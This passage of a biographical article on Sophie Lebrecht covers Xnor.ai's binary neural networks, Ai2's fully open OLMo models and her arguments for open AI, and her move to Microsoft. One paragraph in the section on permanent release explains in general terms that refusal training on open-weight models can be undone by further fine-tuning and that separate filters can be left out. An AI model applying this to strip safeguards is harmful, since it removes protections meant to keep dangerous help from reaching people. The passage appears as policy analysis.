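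Christopher Kruse later replaced Lebrecht as chief executive of Neon Labs, and Lebrecht became chief science officer. Neon Labs announced the change in a July 2016 press release, *Neon appoints Christopher Kruse as Chief Executive Officer*. The programme for the Online News Association's 2015 conference had still listed Lebrecht as chief executive.

According to The Org, Lebrecht left Neon in January 2017, six months after the free version launched. There seems to be no public account of what happened to the company, including whether it closed or was sold.

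### Xnor.ai and binary neural networks

In October 2017 Lebrecht joined Xnor.ai, a Seattle company that ran neural networks on small, cheap devices such as cameras. Ali Farhadi and Mohammad Rastegari had founded it that year as a spin-off from Ai2. Xnor.ai first raised $2.6 million, then $12 million in a round led by Madrona Venture Group, according to *Apple Acquires Edge Processing AI Startup Xnor for $200M* (2020). Lebrecht started as director of operations and became senior vice-president of strategy and operations. Little is public about what she did in either post.

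The company's technique came from research that Lebrecht had no part in. Neural networks for images spend most of their time multiplying inputs by weights, the numbers that a network learns in training, and adding up the results. A weight normally takes 32 bits of memory. *XNOR-Net* (Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues, 2016), which Farhadi co-wrote, reduced each weight to a single bit that records only whether it is positive or negative.

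Their method replaces a group of weights W with αB, where B is a list of +1s and −1s and α is a single positive scale factor. For n weights, the squared error is nα² − 2α(W·B) + W·W. The error is smallest when every entry in B has the same sign as the weight it replaces, because that makes W·B as large as possible. The best α is then the average absolute value of the weights.

In the fully binary version, the inputs get the same treatment, with a scale factor β. The computer can then replace multiplication with XNOR, a logical operation that gives 1 when two bits match and 0 when they differ. Here is an example with four weights and four inputs, where 1 stands for a positive number and 0 for a negative one:

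| Weight | Input | Exact product | Weight bit | Input bit | XNOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The exact products add up to 1.5. In binary form there are three matches and one mismatch, which gives 3 − 1 = 2. The average size of the weights is 0.5 and that of the inputs is 0.75, so the binary answer is 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.75. If only the weights are binary, the answer is 1.0.

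An answer of half the true value is a large error, but the network can learn to work with the approximation. During training, Rastegari and colleagues used the binary weights to compute the network's output and errors, but applied the corrections to a full-precision copy of the weights. Each correction is tiny, so rounding the weights to +1 or −1 after each one would erase it. They no longer needed the copy after training.

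Storing each weight in one bit instead of 32 cuts the memory for the weights by a factor of 32. Speed improves because the processor can handle 64 binary operations in one step. For a typical layer, with 256 channels and three-by-three-pixel filters, the researchers calculated a 62-fold speed-up and measured a 58-fold one, excluding the time spent on memory. The first and last layers would gain much less, so the researchers did not make them binary.

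They tested accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The figures show how often each network's first guess was correct.

| Network | Full precision | Binary weights | Binary weights and inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 56.8% | 44.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.3% | 60.8% | 51.2% |
| GoogLeNet variant | 71.3% | 65.5% | Not reported |

The best results for speed and accuracy came from different versions. AlexNet with binary weights was as accurate as the original but only about twice as fast, and on some processors no faster. The 58-fold speed-up also required binary inputs, which lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 12 percentage points. ResNet-18, a newer and more accurate network, lost accuracy in both versions. The fully binary AlexNet was still much more accurate than an earlier binary method, which reached 27.9%.

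### Apple's purchase and Lebrecht's years there

Apple bought Xnor.ai in January 2020. GeekWire broke the news and put the price at around $200 million, citing anonymous sources. It also found a Delaware merger filing dated 8 January, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Acquires Seattle AI Startup Xnor.ai for $200 Million USD*. Apple did not comment on the price, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral (2020), so the figure remains an estimate. It would be nearly 14 times the $14.6 million in total funding reported in *Apple Reportedly Acquires Xnor* (Ward-Foxton, 2020).

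Xnor.ai had about 70 employees. Intel and Amazon had held formal talks with the company, and Microsoft had also approached it, according to a summary of GeekWire's *Xnor.ai* follow-up report. Until November 2019, Xnor.ai's software detected people in images from low-cost Wyze security cameras.

Apple would not discuss its plans for the technology. An analyst quoted in *Apple buys artificial intelligence startup Xnor.ai* (Reisinger, 2020) guessed that Apple would use it to improve iPhone photographs.

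Lebrecht moved to Apple with the purchase and worked there as a machine learning manager. GeekWire reports that Lebrecht worked alongside Farhadi, who led machine learning efforts there. Public sources do not seem to list the products or projects Lebrecht managed, or the size of the team. Farhadi returned to Ai2 as chief executive in July 2023, and Lebrecht left Apple to follow in August.

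## Chief operating officer of Ai2 and the move to Microsoft

Farhadi became Ai2's chief executive on 31 July 2023. In the announcement (Ai2, 2023), he called for research in which "data, algorithms, and models are open and available to all". Lebrecht joined as chief operating officer the following month. She later told the technology news site Runtime that she had come mainly because Ai2 was well placed to lead the open-source AI movement.

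Little is public about what the job involved. The World Economic Forum's profile of Lebrecht gives the title as "Chief of Operations and Strategy", which suggests the job went beyond day-to-day management. Ai2 had about 200 staff by the time Lebrecht left, according to GeekWire. No public source seems to credit Lebrecht with a particular model, grant or partnership, so the results of those years are best attributed to the institute.

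### OLMo and fully open models

Ai2's best-known project of the period was OLMo (later written Olmo), a series of large language models whose name stands for "open language model". Ai2 had begun the project before Farhadi and Lebrecht arrived. The newsletter that announced Farhadi's appointment already named Iz Beltagy and Dirk Groeneveld as OLMo's research and engineering leads.

Ai2 released the first model, OLMo 7B, in February 2024 with support from the chipmaker AMD, the data company Databricks, and researchers at Harvard and the University of Washington, according to Axios' *Allen Institute for AI releases fully open-source large language model* (2024). "7B" refers to the model's seven billion parameters, or weights.

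OLMo differed from most other models in how much Ai2 published with it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes the training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and evaluation tools. The distinction affects what an outsider can do:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
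|---|---|---|---|
| Ask it questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run and modify a private copy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Search its training data | No | Only if the developer publishes the data | Yes |
| Repeat its training from the start | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power |
| Escape the developer's later restrictions | No | Yes | Yes |

Companies often describe open-weight models as open source, a label Ai2 has disputed. GeekWire reported that when OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025, Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo, welcomed them but argued that they were not open enough.

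Ai2 released several more models and tools while Lebrecht was there:

| Date | Release | Description |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Molmo | Models that work with images as well as text |
| November 2024 | Tülu 3 | Data, code and methods for post-training |
| November 2024 | OLMo 2 | Second generation of the language models |
| 2025 | OLMoTrace | A tool that matches a model's output to its training text |
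| Late 2025 | Olmo 3 | Third generation of the language models |
| March 2026 | Olmo Hybrid | A 7B language model that combines two network designs |

Post-training is the stage in which developers turn a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. For Tülu 3, Ai2's researchers used a method they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct answers. Nathan Lambert, who helped lead this work, recalls in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the aim was to start from Meta's Llama 3 base model and do better than Meta's own post-training. Tülu 3 wasn't fully open because Meta had not released Llama's training data.

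How well the models performed depends on the comparison. A February 2025 WNYT interview with Farhadi, *AI nonprofit CEO says 'closed nature' of most artificial intelligence research hinders innovation*, describes the largest Tülu 3 model as a rival to OpenAI's and DeepSeek's on several benchmarks. Looking back in 2026, Lambert writes that Ai2's models were "far from the frontier in performance", even against models of similar size, but thinks their influence came from giving other researchers published methods to build on. Usage figures partly support this. On leaving, Farhadi cited more than 300 models and other releases with over 33 million downloads, though downloads don't show how many people used them or for what.

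The US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia are backing a $152 million, five-year Ai2 project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). Ai2 received the award in August 2025 to build open models for fields such as materials science, biology and energy, GeekWire reports. Noah Smith, a senior research director at Ai2, leads the project. Ai2 also joined the Cancer AI Alliance, which the Fred Hutch Cancer Center in Seattle leads.

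### Lebrecht's case for open models

Lebrecht set out her views on AI policy in Runtime's *AI2's Sophie Lebrecht*, which seems to be her only substantial interview on the subject. The interview is undated, but Runtime excerpted it in a newsletter, *Why open GenAI is safe GenAI*, that also covers the release of Anthropic's Claude 3 and a Tuesday outage at Meta. Those events date the newsletter to 5 March 2024, about a month after the first OLMo release.

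Lebrecht's first argument is that nobody can fully explain why a model behaves as it does without knowing what it learned from. Companies such as Meta had let people use their models but not, as Lebrecht put it, see "under the hood". Hajishirzi made the same complaint about closed models in an Ai2 newsletter (2024), comparing researchers who rely on them to astronomers who know the Solar System only from newspaper pictures.

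OLMoTrace, one of the tools that Ai2 (2025) discussed with users on Reddit, finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data, and shows the user the documents that contain them. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle, for example, the user may find a web page with the same mistake. Users can't do this with an open-weight model whose training data hasn't been released.

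A match shows that the text was in the model's training data, but not that it caused the answer. The model could have learned the wrong date from many other pages that word it differently. A stronger test would be to remove all the pages with the mistake, retrain the model and see whether the mistake disappears. That requires the training code as well as the data, and more computing power than most researchers have.

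Researchers can also learn a good deal from the weights without the data. They can study which parts of a network are active when it answers, or change those parts and watch the effect. Lebrecht's argument is strongest for questions about where a behaviour came from.

Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) gives examples of such questions. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used Olmo's weights and training data to study demographic bias in clinical uses, and to check whether models' stated knowledge cutoffs match the information they rely on. Another team from Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and saved versions from different points in its training. They found that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions in the data can make a model's progress look greater than it is. Ai2 chose these examples to promote its approach, but the last study would be very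 hard to reproduce with a model whose training data were secret.

It also bears on Lebrecht's second argument, that scientists don't yet know how to evaluate generative AI and that regulation has to wait until they do. Earlier AI mostly made predictions that people could easily check. In her example, a system labels a picture as a red ball, and the label is either right or wrong. A chatbot's reply is much harder to score because it has to suit both the task and the person asking.

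Even on tests with clear answers, scores can overstate a model's ability. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems of a certain kind, and a benchmark contains 100 of them. If the training data include paraphrases of 20 of those problems and the model has learned all 20 answers, its expected score is 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. Someone without access to the training data could easily mistake the extra eight points for greater ability.

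Lebrecht is right that a rule requiring models to be "safe" needs a way to measure safety. But governments can require companies to report accidents, protect their models from theft or publish their test results without settling how to score a chatbot's replies. Some of these rules would also produce evidence needed to improve evaluation. Deciding what counts as an appropriate reply is partly a choice about values, so science alone can't finish the work she wants done before regulation.

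Lebrecht's third argument was that if only a few companies can develop large models, too few people will gain the skills needed to respond when someone misuses one. Open models, she said, would let many more researchers work with the technology. While Lebrecht was there, Ai2 took a similar position in its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, which asked for funding for several types of institution and more collaboration between fields (Ai2, 2025).

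Lebrecht added that generative AI may be one of the first technologies to spread before people understood it, but there are many earlier cases. Steam engines were in use for more than a century before physicists developed thermodynamics, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. These cases suggest that society can sometimes manage a technology it doesn't fully understand, though they don't weaken the reasons for studying AI models.

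### The objection that release is permanent

Runtime had asked Lebrecht about the worry that open models put dangerous abilities within almost anyone's reach. The main difficulty is that a developer can't take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A company that finds criminals using its closed model can block their accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model.

They can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but anyone with the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies. Filters that check questions and answers are even easier to avoid, because they are usually separate programs that a user can leave out.

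Lebrecht answered that more openness would produce more people able to deal with misuse. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly they can act. If an open model helps attackers exploit a weakness in computer systems, outside experts who study the model may find the weakness and warn people to repair it. They can do less about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because a single successful attack could kill many people and a defence such as a vaccine takes much longer to prepare.

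The difficulty of evaluating models, which Lebrecht used to argue for openness, also supports caution. If developers can't reliably measure what a model can do, they can't be sure it is safe to release in a form they can't withdraw. If they keep the model closed, they can still correct a mistake. Outsiders are more likely to find the mistake if they can examine the model, as Lebrecht could reply, but by then the dangerous version may already be in circulation.

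Opinion has moved towards openness since the interview. Introducing a discussion for the website Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2025) describe initial concerns that the security risks of open-source models outweighed the benefits, and say that opinion then quickly turned in the models' favour. This change could reflect competition between countries as much as new evidence about the risks. Ai2 argued in 2026 that trust in AI requires independent researchers to examine the evidence behind a model, and that without open models, control over the field's direction could pass to a few companies.

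The case for releasing a model therefore depends heavily on its abilities. If Ai2's models were well behind the best ones, as Lambert says, releasing them probably gave criminals little they could not get elsewhere. But that gap also limits what researchers can learn from the models about the most capable systems, which may behave differently. Companies with those systems might compromise by letting approved researchers search the training data while keeping the weights private. That would satisfy much of Lebrecht's first argument, though it would do less to spread the practical expertise her third was about.

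### The departure from Ai2

On 12 March 2026, Ai2 told its staff that Farhadi was stepping down and would leave the next day. Lebrecht was leaving too. Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, became interim chief executive, a role Clark had filled after the first chief executive, Oren Etzioni, left in 2022.

The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had been discussing Farhadi's departure for about six months. Farhadi wanted to research the largest models, an area where companies were spending billions of dollars a year. Hilf called the cost of open research at that scale "extraordinary" and said the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of charitable money. He added that all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded and that the departures would not affect OMAI or the Cancer AI Alliance.

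GeekWire later reported another cause, citing unnamed people familiar with the situation. Ai2's main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under instructions left by Paul Allen. These people said the fund was replacing its overall annual support for Ai2 with funding for projects that Ai2 would have to propose. They expected the fund to favour practical applications over building open-source foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt for particular tasks.

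A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its programme strategies, but did not deny the change to proposals in that reply. The timing also fits the report, since the fund launched publicly in August 2025, about a month before Farhadi and Hilf began their discussions. Lambert, who left Ai2 in June 2026, writes that changes were clearly coming once Olmo 3 was out, and that no big post-training project of Lambert's started after that.

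These accounts explain why people who build large models would leave, but they explain much less about why Lebrecht, who ran operations, did. She had worked with Farhadi at Xnor.ai and Apple before following him to Ai2, so she may have wanted to keep working with him, but none of the reports gives her reasons.

Ai2 has continued to publish open models and tools. A new computing cluster for OMAI began operating in May 2026, and in October the institute released Olmo-core 3, software for training large language models. Many of its other announcements that year concerned robots, climate, satellite data and cancer research. This fits the reported preference for applications, although Ai2 already worked in some of these areas under Farhadi. Ai2's *Newsletter archive* lists a May 2026 interview with Clark as interim chief executive. It has no headline about a permanent successor up to November.

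### Microsoft's Superintelligence team

Later in March, GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Lebrecht, Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, who had led the development of Molmo. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. Besides the first four, the group included Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski.

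They joined the Superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Microsoft formed the team in November 2025, after renegotiating its agreement with OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), the earlier agreement had barred Microsoft from pursuing its own research on artificial general intelligence and limited the computing power it could use to train a model. Microsoft now wants to depend less on OpenAI's models.

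Suleyman calls the team's goal "humanist superintelligence". Microsoft AI's announcement describes systems that focus on particular problems and work within limits, rather than an unlimited, highly autonomous system. The intended uses include health care, energy and AI companions. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

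These are statements of intent, and it is too early to say how far the team will follow them when control and capability conflict. Jungco (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI CEO* that Microsoft AI had seven new models by June 2026 and Suleyman saw them as building blocks for superintelligence. They included models for reasoning and coding, abilities that other leading companies are also developing.

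In a LinkedIn post about the new recruits, Suleyman wrote that Lebrecht had scaled Ai2's operations and its open-source efforts, and mentioned Neon Labs and her doctorate. This is the most specific public description of her contribution at Ai2, though it comes from her new employer and gives no figures or examples.

A Microsoft spokesperson told GeekWire that the former Ai2 staff were working on the team's core mission and on post-training, but did not specify Lebrecht's role. As of December 2026, her title at Microsoft does not seem to be public. She also does not appear to have spoken publicly about open models since the move. Taking the job is not in itself evidence that she has changed her mind about them.
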